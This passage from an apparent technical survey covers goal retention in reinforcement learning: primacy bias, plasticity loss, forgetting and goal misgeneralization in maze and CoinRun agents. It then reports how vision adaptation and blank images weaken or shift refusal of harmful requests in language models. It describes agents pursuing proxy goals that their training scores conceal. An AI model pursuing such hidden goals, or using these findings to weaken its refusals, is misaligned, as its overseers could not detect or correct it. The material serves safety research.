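Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a problem that seems almost the opposite of churn. An agent can fit its earliest experience so closely that it fails to learn from later experience. They let a simulated four-legged robot take 100 steps, trained its network 100,000 times on those steps, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after nearly a million more steps.

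In a less extreme case, an agent that updated its network nine times per step also performed poorly. A newly initialised agent given the same stored experience learned quickly, so the fault was in the first agent's network, not its data.

As a remedy, they reset some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals and kept the replay buffer. The table shows the average score of the middle half of runs, which limits the influence of extreme results. The Atari scores use a different scale from the others.

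| Agent and tasks | Layers reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| DrQ, control from images | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |
| SAC, control from numerical inputs | All | 501 | 656 |

SAC is the most informative case for goals, because a full reset erases its features, value estimates and policy. If tested immediately after a reset, the agent would show neither its old skill nor its old goal. But on a running task where resets brought no lasting benefit, it regained its previous score within a few thousand steps. Emptying the replay buffer as well seriously harmed performance.

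The agent can relearn its behaviour from the buffer because each record includes the reward the agent received. It therefore relearns whatever objective those records contain. If the designers moved the exit in the hallway and reset the robot without clearing or relabelling its buffer, the robot would first learn to reach the old exit.

Later work has qualified the case for resets. If an agent samples one record per step uniformly from its buffer, then by step 1,000,000 it will have drawn a record from step 1,000 about ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 times on average, and one from step 500,000 only about ln(2) ≈ 0.7 times. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* reports that old records remain overrepresented however often the network is reset, and therefore also reduces how often the agent samples them. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity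 Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to three control tasks. Methods that preserve the ability to learn helped on the two harder tasks, but in the most difficult noisy settings the main problem was unstable value estimates.

### Loss of plasticity

A network's ability to keep learning is called its plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested it with a simulated ant rewarded for moving forward efficiently (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, *Nature*, 2024). When they changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, an ant trained with standard PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

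The ant also failed when the friction stayed the same. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. It was still training on the same reward function, but most of the units in its network had become dormant, meaning they almost never produced any output. Continued reward can therefore restore a lost skill or target only if the network can still learn. The experiment measured only reward, but capability loss is the simplest explanation for the result.

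Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces little-used units during ordinary training:

1. After each update, the algorithm calculates every unit's contribution, which is the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.1 contributes 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.
2. It keeps a running average for each unit, giving the newest contribution a weight of 1%.
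3. At a fixed slow rate, it replaces the unit with the lowest average. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001 per update, this happens about once every 200 updates.
4. The new unit gets random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, like the units OpenAI added when it widened a layer. The algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to learn.

Combined with a slight penalty on large weights, this kept the ant improving throughout 50 million steps of constant friction.

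The contribution measure depends on recent activity and does not refer to the goal. A unit that responds only to a rare hazard might therefore look useless and be replaced. The score would hardly change until the agent met the hazard again.

*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) later found the same problem in on-policy agents, which learn only from fresh experience, across gridworlds and video games. Several remedies developed for other kinds of training failed, and some were worse than doing nothing.

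Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, link plasticity loss to churn. They find that the gradients for different inputs become more alike during long training, so each update has larger side effects on other states. Penalizing churn improved performance in most of 24 continual learning environments. Dohare and colleagues concluded that sustained learning needs a continual source of randomness in the weights. The churn penalty adds no randomness, so its success counts against that conclusion, though it may reduce plasticity loss without preventing it indefinitely.

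Another warning sign is a loss that becomes flat in most directions, which leaves gradient descent with little to follow. Prakash, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, find that this happens before a network fails on a new task. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that the amount of randomness in a PPO agent's actions strongly affects how much plasticity it loses, but say that researchers have not clearly identified the causal mechanisms.

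### Catastrophic forgetting

An agent can keep its plasticity, or ability to learn, and still lose what it learned earlier. In catastrophic forgetting, training on a new task ruins performance on an old one. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that changing the network's activation function reduced plasticity loss but did not stop new learning from interfering with old learning.

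Forgetting involves the same side effects as churn. If the agent no longer visits the old task, nothing corrects the changes that new training makes there. Hidekel and Raviv, in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, predict these changes before training on the new task begins, using the overlap between the two tasks' gradients. Their prediction is essentially exact when the encoder is frozen and only a linear output layer is trained.

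Replay, the simplest defence, mixes stored experience from old tasks into new training. The stored data stays fixed, and if it consists of raw observations, the current encoder can process them again, so replay still works when the features drift.

A second approach penalises changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, minimises

L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²,

where L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ\* is a weight's value after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how strongly that weight affects the old outputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 costs 2.5 if F is 20 but only 0.025 if F is 0.2. This holds the important weights nearly fixed.

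Distillation from the old policy holds behaviour fixed, but it matters which states are used to compare the two policies. *NeuroSynth* (2026) replays states from the first task and penalises the learning policy for choosing differently from a frozen network. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) stores no old data and rewards the model for staying close to its earlier policy while it works on the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that closeness on the new task's data doesn't limit how far behaviour can drift on earlier tasks. For example, a robot learning to work in a kitchen could stay close to its old policy there while its choices in the hallway change completely.

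Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli offer a stronger guarantee in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*. They restrict training to a set of weights that provably preserve the agent's behaviour on old tasks. They tested the method in two small environments, a frozen lake and a lunar lander.

None of these defences holds the objective fixed. The stored data and the old policy's choices can fit more than one goal, as with the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes. Limiting how much the weights change doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps whichever goal it had.

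Preserving behaviour can even work against the objective. The earlier agent went right for a reward of 4 because it couldn't distinguish s₁, where going left gave a reward of 10, from s₂, where going left gave none. If its features later separate the two states, distillation from the old policy still pushes it to go right in both, and it gets 6 less reward than it could on each visit to s₁.

### Large pretrained models that forget little

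Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found that large models may not need these defences. They studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The researchers trained each model on a series of tasks without returning to earlier ones. They used on-policy reinforcement learning and LoRA, a method that freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

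W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and B and A have an inner dimension of 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

The table shows results for one benchmark, in which a simulated arm handles objects in different spatial arrangements. Forgetting is the average fall in success rate on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

| Method | What it holds fixed | Final success | Forgetting |
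|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning with LoRA | Original weights, as in the other methods | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| EWC | Important weights in the correction | 66.1% | 0.7 |
| Expert replay | Demonstrations of old tasks | 80.2% | 0.6 |
| Dark experience replay | Old states and the outputs stored with them | 73.4% | 4.7 |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) did not reduce forgetting here, and it made new tasks harder to learn. Hu and colleagues found that forgetting increased significantly when they removed any one of three components: the large pretrained model, LoRA or on-policy training. The published version covers three models and five benchmarks, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one model.

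This shows that plain fine-tuning does not always cause severe forgetting, but the conditions were favourable. The model in the table already succeeded about 57% of the time before training, so it may not have needed to change much. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* reports forgetting across reinforcement learning methods in vision-language models, using a benchmark that accounts for how familiar the tasks are and how much the model has left to learn.

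These models also need to retain less information about their goals, because every episode includes an instruction that specifies the target. Success on an old task shows that the model still connects the instruction with the right behaviour, but not what it would do if the instruction were missing or ambiguous.

### Equal training scores and different behaviour

*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence that networks can differ in ways their scores don't show. Its method, ITER, periodically trains a new network to copy the current agent's actions and value estimates, mixed with some training on the reward. The new network then replaces the old one. The new network learns its features from more stable data than the original did, because the agent it copies is already competent.

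In a video game called Climber, agents with ITER scored about the same as agents without it on the levels they trained on, but higher on new levels.

A more controlled experiment used image classification. The researchers first trained networks on flawed data, such as wrong labels that they gradually corrected, and then trained them for much longer on the full, correct data. These networks classified the training images almost as well as a network trained only on correct data, but they did worse on new images. New networks trained only on the first networks' outputs for the training images recovered the lost accuracy.

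Igl and colleagues attribute this to "legacy features", which a network learns early and keeps because they are still fairly useful. Early features that supported only about 30% accuracy on the final task caused little lasting harm, while those that supported about 60% caused far more. The network apparently replaced the useless features and built on the mediocre ones. Whether early goals persist in a similar way is a separate question. Experiments that train maze agents on one goal and then another address it more directly.

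Igl and colleagues measured returns and accuracy, so their results don't show whether the agents without ITER pursued different targets on new levels or were less skilled there. Nikishin and colleagues' results are even less conclusive because they tested reset agents on the tasks used for training. If every door in those tasks were red, an agent that looked for doors before a reset and for red objects afterwards would return to the same score.

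## Maze agents trained on one goal and then another

Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent, which might have learned to seek either doors or red objects, was hypothetical. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues produced the same kind of ambiguity in a real agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and receives a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers trained it for.

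The agent's score makes this easy to miss. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But a script that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably got most of its coins by accident. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

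### Several goals fit the same training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines an agent's training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's actions in the states it visited during training were optimal. For the CoinRun agent, the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level", so more training on the same levels can't rule out either goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version. Suppose two objectives have the same optimal policies throughout training but conflict elsewhere. A method that could produce any capable agent that is optimal in training could then produce one with the wrong goal.

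Something other than the reward therefore determines which goal the agent learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point to chance, such as the network's random starting weights, and to the network's inductive biases, the kinds of solution it tends to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that depend on simple features or give more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

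The features an agent learns also limit the goals it can pursue. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert trained with randomly placed coins, and they trained two controllers to decide when the expert should take over. One controller received the game's images and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features and called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges.

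Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, since a controller can fail to use information that the features contain. But the explanation is plausible, because representing the coin and the end wall separately does not help a network when the two always appear together. If it is right, the agent could not have pursued the coin in the new levels until its representation changed.

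A training goal can also be ambiguous between colour and shape. When Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two objects had not been equally visible, because shrinking the game's images for the agent made lines disappear about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time.

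They redrew the objects, simplified the mazes and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and its training mazes. Most of these agents also preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many chose a green line over a yellow gem, while others chose the gem. Yellow in a digital image is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either colour channel. An agent that relies on the green channel can still detect a green line but may overlook a red one. The apparent preference for colour or shape was therefore partly an arbitrary choice of channel.

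Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured skill separately from preference by counting the steps an agent took to reach either object. Their trained agents took about 4 steps, compared with 96 for a random agent.

An example from Shah and colleagues shows how a change in representation can hide a wrong goal. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert that did so. When the researchers flipped the agent's images upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. With normal images and a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner expertly while losing reward. Its goal had apparently always been to follow its partner, but with flipped images it navigated too badly for anyone to tell.

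### Training on levels where the goals conflict

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when informative levels like these are rarer.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching some cheese, which is in the corner of the maze in 999 levels out of 1,000. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so ordinary training could easily settle for it. Its regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return it gets there, can still be as high as 1 in the rare level. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy

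min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ),

where G is the expected regret and Λ is a mix of levels chosen by an adversary to make that regret as large as possible. Against a policy that ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the cheese is somewhere else.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results for returns between 0 and 1. If the goals conflict in at most a fraction ε of training levels, ordinary training may find a policy that is within ε of the best average return but pursues the wrong goal after deployment. Under minimax regret, any policy within ε of the optimum loses at most ε after deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This guarantee assumes the policy can observe everything that differs between levels. A mouse whose representation leaves out the cheese would still have high regret in some levels, because it couldn't adjust its behavior to them.

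The researchers tested the idea in three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests, and the wrong goal was to collect more keys than it needed. The right and wrong goals conflicted in 0.001% to 10% of training levels. Ordinary training needed conflicts in about 10% of levels to teach the right goal in the corner and key tasks, and 1% in the dish task. All the regret-based methods taught it at 1% in the corner task, and some did so at lower rates.

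The best of these methods, ACCEL with exact regret, avoided goal misgeneralization in all three tasks at every rate above zero. ACCEL stores high-regret levels and edits them slightly to create more. The researchers could calculate exact regret because they had a program that solved each maze. When ACCEL had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the key task, where the agent rarely reached a good result by chance. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) develops an estimate that better identifies difficult levels, with the largest benefits in large environments.

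If the goals never conflict in training, an adversary that only selects levels can't find any where they do. ACCEL could still succeed when its edits could create such levels, but this requires a correct reward in them. Armstrong and colleagues instead used a proprietary algorithm that compared unlabelled images from new CoinRun levels with the training levels. It produced two candidate rewards, much as Stuart Armstrong had proposed for ontological crises. After a person picked the reward for reaching the coin, the retrained agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates got it in 65.42%.

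### Twelve objects and two rounds of training

The CoinRun agents trained on one reward throughout. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) changed the reward partway through training and examined what remained of the earlier goal.

The agents moved through random 8 × 8 mazes, which they saw as colour images. Each maze contained a goal object that was black, red or blue and had the shape of a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. Episodes also ended after 200 steps.

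The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object, so one copy could get its original goal again. They left out blue objects because blue should behave like red, as each uses a single colour channel. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. For a later analysis, they trained another 190 agents with an unrewarded object, or distractor, in some of the training mazes, bringing the total to 298.

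Each preference test placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither. The tests also included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

### From choices to scores

Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between two objects, so Brown and Young first checked whether they did. They used Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rate players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A is

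1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

Under this formula, odds multiply. If an agent chooses a red cross over a blue ring three times as often as the reverse, and the blue ring over a black plus twice as often, it should choose the red cross over the black plus six times as often, or in about 86% of cases. These odds correspond to Elo gaps of 191, 120 and 311 points. If the agent instead usually chose the black plus over the red cross, no set of scores would fit all three preferences.

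The researchers also score "neither", and they set that score to zero. Suppose an agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 20 and neither in 20. The researchers compare two outcomes at a time. A makes up 75% of the episodes that end in A or B, and 75% of those that end in A or "neither", while B and "neither" are equally common. A therefore scores 191 and B scores 0.

For each agent, they fitted 24 object scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, where the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the agents had fairly stable preferences, including for objects they had never encountered in training.

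Object scores are a better guide to an agent's goals than average reward, but they still depend partly on its skill. An object can score below "neither" because the agent doesn't seek it or because an unfamiliar image makes the agent get stuck. An agent can also run into one object on the way to another. In the smaller mazes that Ramanauskas and Şimşek used, an agent heading for a visible object crossed an invisible one about 20% of the time. Comparing two objects that the same agent can reach easily gives the clearest evidence of what it prefers.

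### Early values persist

Brown and Young scored a feature such as redness by averaging the scores of all objects that had it. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. The balance between shape and colour depended on the goal. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red objects.

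Agents often still valued features of the first goal after the second stage of training. For example, an agent trained on a blue object and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and objects with the first goal's shape. To check that the first stage caused this, the researchers compared such agents with others trained the same way, except that their first goal lacked the feature. Scores for the feature were much higher when it had been part of the first goal.

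When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features. An agent trained on one red object and then on a red cross valued redness more than before, but valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order of the goals could change the final preferences considerably when they shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they didn't.

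The training scores would not have revealed this. Rewards often dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered. Without distractors, the new mazes contained only the new goal object, so an agent that still preferred the old one could not choose it. The quick recovery also suggests that the agents had not simply lost plasticity, although Brown and Young think the weak learning of new features resembles that problem.

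### A rule for how values build up

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method called latent policy gradients. It leaves out the agent's 4.8 million network weights and tracks only ten numbers, collected in a vector w, one for each colour and shape. A vector φ describes an object, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. A matrix S accounts for some features being easier to learn than others, and for training on one feature affecting the value of another. The object's value is

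v = φ · Sw,

and the model's probability that the agent reaches it when it is the only object is p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

The model assumes that training increases

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy term h(p) favours some randomness, and τ controls its strength. Without it, the value of the goal would keep growing forever. The chain rule gives the direction in which training changes w:

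1. Differentiating J by p gives 1 + τ ln((1 − p)/p). Since (1 − p)/p = e⁻ᵛ, this equals 1 − τv.
2. Differentiating p by v gives p(1 − p).
3. Differentiating v by w gives Sᵀφ.

The product is (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ. Every update therefore moves w along the same line, Sᵀφ, and the updates stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The final vector must be w_old + aSᵀφ for some number a, and setting its value for the goal equal to 1/τ gives

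w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

Geometrically, this is a projection. It makes the smallest change to w that gives the current goal its target value, and it does not erase the value of features that the current goal lacks.

Suppose S is the identity matrix, so that all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, and the target value 1/τ is 1. Each object has two features, so ‖φ‖² is 2, and each feature of the goal receives half of the missing value. An agent that starts from zero and trains on a red cross ends with 0.5 for red and 0.5 for cross. If it then trains on a red diamond, red already provides 0.5, so red and diamond each gain half of the missing 0.5, or 0.25.

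| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then black diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After training on a red cross and then a red diamond, the agent still prefers a black cross, worth 0.5, to a black diamond, worth 0.25. In the model, when the agent reaches one of the two, it reaches the cross about 56% of the time. The agent even values the red cross, at 1.25, above its current goal, the red diamond, at 1. The table also reproduces the effect of training order. Swapping the stages matters when both goals are red, but after training on a red cross and a black diamond, all four features have the same value in either order.

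If the old goal, a red cross, appears as a distractor while the agent trains on the red diamond, the agent loses the reward when it goes to the cross, so training reduces the value it assigns to crosses.

The real agents learned some features more easily than others. With the S that Brown and Young fitted to their data, training from zero on a red cross puts about two thirds of the goal's value on the cross and one third on red. Training from zero on a red diamond puts about 56% on red and 44% on the diamond. This matches the difference between the two agents described above.

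### How much of the behaviour the rule explains

The full model has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with versions that omit part of an agent's training history. The table shows how often each version predicted the preferred object, excluding near-ties. The last column disregards episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

| Version | Correct, all episodes | Correct, episodes where the agent reached an object |
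|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Ignores every stage except the last | 77.3% | 71.7% |

Early training matters, because leaving it out makes predictions about seven to ten percentage points worse. Order matters much less across all the agents than for particular pairs of goals. The full model also predicted two-stage agents fairly well when fitted only to one-stage agents. Its error was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the version that uses only the last stage and 0.378 for a model that assigns every outcome the same probability.

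### From a new goal to a new representation

Each agent in the study had a single random seed. Averaging over agents with similar training partly makes up for this, so the averages are more reliable than individual results. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents that differed only in their seeds, exactly one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

Brown and Young also used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with no more than two stages. Other learners may forget early goals. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), agents first learned conduct from humans and then trained on a reward only for completing tasks. In one set of networks, the probability of a violation rose from below 0.7% to 99.9% after 500 generations of the new training. Another type of network kept replaying all its earlier experience and still had a probability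 of at most 0.01%.

Brown and Young changed the goal object but kept the form of the agent's input the same, which is the most important limit on applying their results to refinement. The network's features presumably shifted during the second stage, but the researchers did not measure this. Their results therefore don't show whether refining a representation changes an agent's goal. They do show that a preference can outlast millions of steps of training on a different reward. Such persistence after a refinement would help if the agent had learned the intended goal, but would do harm if it had learned a proxy.

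The projection rule also suggests how a coarse early representation could have a lasting effect on an agent's values. Suppose an agent can at first distinguish only colours, and it trains on a red cross until the value of red reaches 1. Engineers then refine the representation to include shape and continue training on the same goal. The red cross already has its target value, so the rule predicts no further change, and the value of crosses stays at 0. If the agent could distinguish both colours and shapes from the start, red and crosses would each have a value of 0.5.

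Both agents would earn full reward in training, but the refined one would choose a red diamond over a black cross, while the other would have no preference. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. Once an animal has learned that a light reliably predicts food, it learns little about a tone added later. Brown and Young did not test this case, and real networks may not follow the rule after a refinement. If they do, an agent trained on the same reward would not learn to use its new distinctions unless the training mazes also included red objects of other shapes that give no reward.

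## Language models given images or a different tokenizer

Brown and Young gave their maze agents a new goal and kept the form of the input the same. Developers of language models often change the form of the input instead, and expect a model that already follows instructions and declines harmful requests to keep doing so.

The model acquired these dispositions in earlier training, often preference training, which makes answers that people rate highly more likely. Training after a change of input usually includes no such ratings and teaches the model to reproduce given captions, answers or documents. A disposition therefore survives only if the model's weights preserve it or the new training data happen to demonstrate it.

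### How an image reaches a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, short pieces such as "cat" or "ing", and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The rest of the network processes these vectors. To add vision, developers attach a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, and a projector, a small network that converts those vectors into the format of the token vectors. In LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model that many studies use, an image takes up 576 places in the same sequence as the user's question.

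Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, describe the usual training in two stages. Developers first train only the projector, on images with captions, to minimise

−log P(caption | projected image).

If the model gives the correct caption a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61, and at 0.5 it is 0.69. After training the projector, developers also train the language model on questions and answers about images. Projector training leaves the language model's weights fixed, so it can't affect the model's answers to plain text, but the later training can.

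### Refusals before and after vision training

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the same model before and after it learned to use images. They started with Llama-2-Chat 7B, which its developers had trained to decline harmful requests, and used automatic classifiers to remove unsafe text and images from the new training data.

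| | Before, text only | After, text only | After, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that received a harmful answer | 10.4% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Safe requests refused | 68.0% | 19.6% | – |

The model's general helpfulness on text hardly changed, so it had not broadly lost capability. The image tests used different requests from the text tests, so the further rise to 96.2% is harder to interpret than the rise from 10.4% to 54.4%.

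### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The adapted model also refused far fewer safe requests, which suggests that it had become readier to answer anything. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, use signal detection theory to distinguish this from a failure to recognise harm. If a model refuses a share H of harmful requests and a share F of harmless ones, then

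separation = z(H) − z(F), and

threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. Separation measures how well the model's refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests. A higher threshold means that it refuses less of everything.

If every response in Lee and colleagues' text results that was not harmful is counted as a refusal, the separation is 0.79 before vision training and 0.75 after it, while the threshold rises from −0.86 to 0.48. This calculation is rough, because the safe requests come from a separate benchmark and some responses are neither harmful nor refusals. But it suggests that the model still distinguished harmful requests from safe ones about as well as before, and had mainly become less inclined to refuse.

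Zhang and colleagues measured how an image affects finished models. They attached a blank white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, none of which mentioned an image. They tested 17 models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, which gave 22 settings. The blank image clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 17 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 more lenient.

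| Model | Harmless requests refused, without and with the image | Harmful requests refused, without and with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0%, 74.1% | 90.1%, 96.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.3%, 77.6% | 96.9%, 98.5% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 22.9%, 3.0% | 90.7%, 71.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on (no clear shift) | 40.9%, 45.3% | 92.7%, 91.6% |

An ordinary photograph usually had about the same effect as the blank image. Filler text of the same length had a much smaller effect, or the opposite effect, in 11 of the 15 settings where the researchers could compare them.

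In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text. Adding a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmful requests only from 97.0% to 98.5%. The table shows almost the same figures for harmful requests, but a rise of 27 percentage points in refusals of harmless ones. A model that already refuses nearly every harmful request can barely refuse more of them, even if its threshold becomes stricter, so testing both kinds of request is more informative than testing harmful ones alone.

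A model's refusal rate is a weak proxy for its objective. A model may answer a harmful request because it fails to recognise the harm, which is a loss of skill, or it may recognise the harm and help anyway, which is closer to a change of goal. It may also have learned to refuse only in one kind of task. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model refused 78.0% of harmful requests when asked to answer a question about an image, but only 9.7% when asked to locate something in one.

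### Images outside the region that text training covered

Adding an image may make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests because it puts the model into internal states that its text training never covered. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B harmful requests that it could answer without the accompanying harmless picture. The model gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of them with the picture, 56.9% with a blank image and 1.9% with no image. In a plot of the model's internal states, requests with images clustered separately from requests without them.

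Their correction moves each state back toward the text cluster:

h\* = h + α(h_text − h_blank).

Here h is the model's state for the request with its picture, h_text its state for the request alone, and h_blank its state for the request with a meaningless image. Suppose one number in these states is 3.5, 1 and 3 respectively, and α is 1. The corrected value is 3.5 + (1 − 3) = 1.5, which removes the effect of having any image but keeps the 0.5 that this particular picture added. (The paper later writes the step with a minus sign, which would push the state further from the text cluster. The version here follows its derivation.)

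The correction lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2% without changing any weights, and accuracy on science questions fell only from 68.0% to 66.1%. This is good evidence that the disposition to refuse was still in the weights. Similarly, the robot arm in Yoneda and colleagues' experiment could still head for the red disc once its encoder supplied the right codes.

The distance between image and text vectors seems to be only part of the problem. Yang and colleagues found that LLaVA's image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from one another. In a small set of models, a larger distance was associated with more unsafe answers. When they penalised this distance during projector training, the average rate of unsafe answers fell only from 50.4% to 44.8%. The original language model's rate was 12.4%, so the penalty removed about 15% of the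 increase.

Studies disagree about the direction of the shift, which also matters. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) finds that images move a model's states partly toward those of safe requests, which makes harmful requests look acceptable. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, find that images can push states toward refusal, whether or not the images are safe. The blank-image results suggest that both can happen, depending on the model.

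D'Incà and colleagues used text alone to find a "refusal direction", the average state for refused harmful requests minus the average state for accepted harmless ones. Their method amplifies a picture's score along this direction only if the score is positive. Before scoring each new picture, they subtracted the average state for plain coloured images from the picture's state. Suppose a safe picture scores 5, an unsafe one 6 and a plain coloured image 5.5. Without the subtraction, both pictures' scores are positive, and amplifying them would make the model refuse everything. With it, the safe picture scores −0.5 and the unsafe one 0.5, so the method amplifies only the unsafe picture's score.

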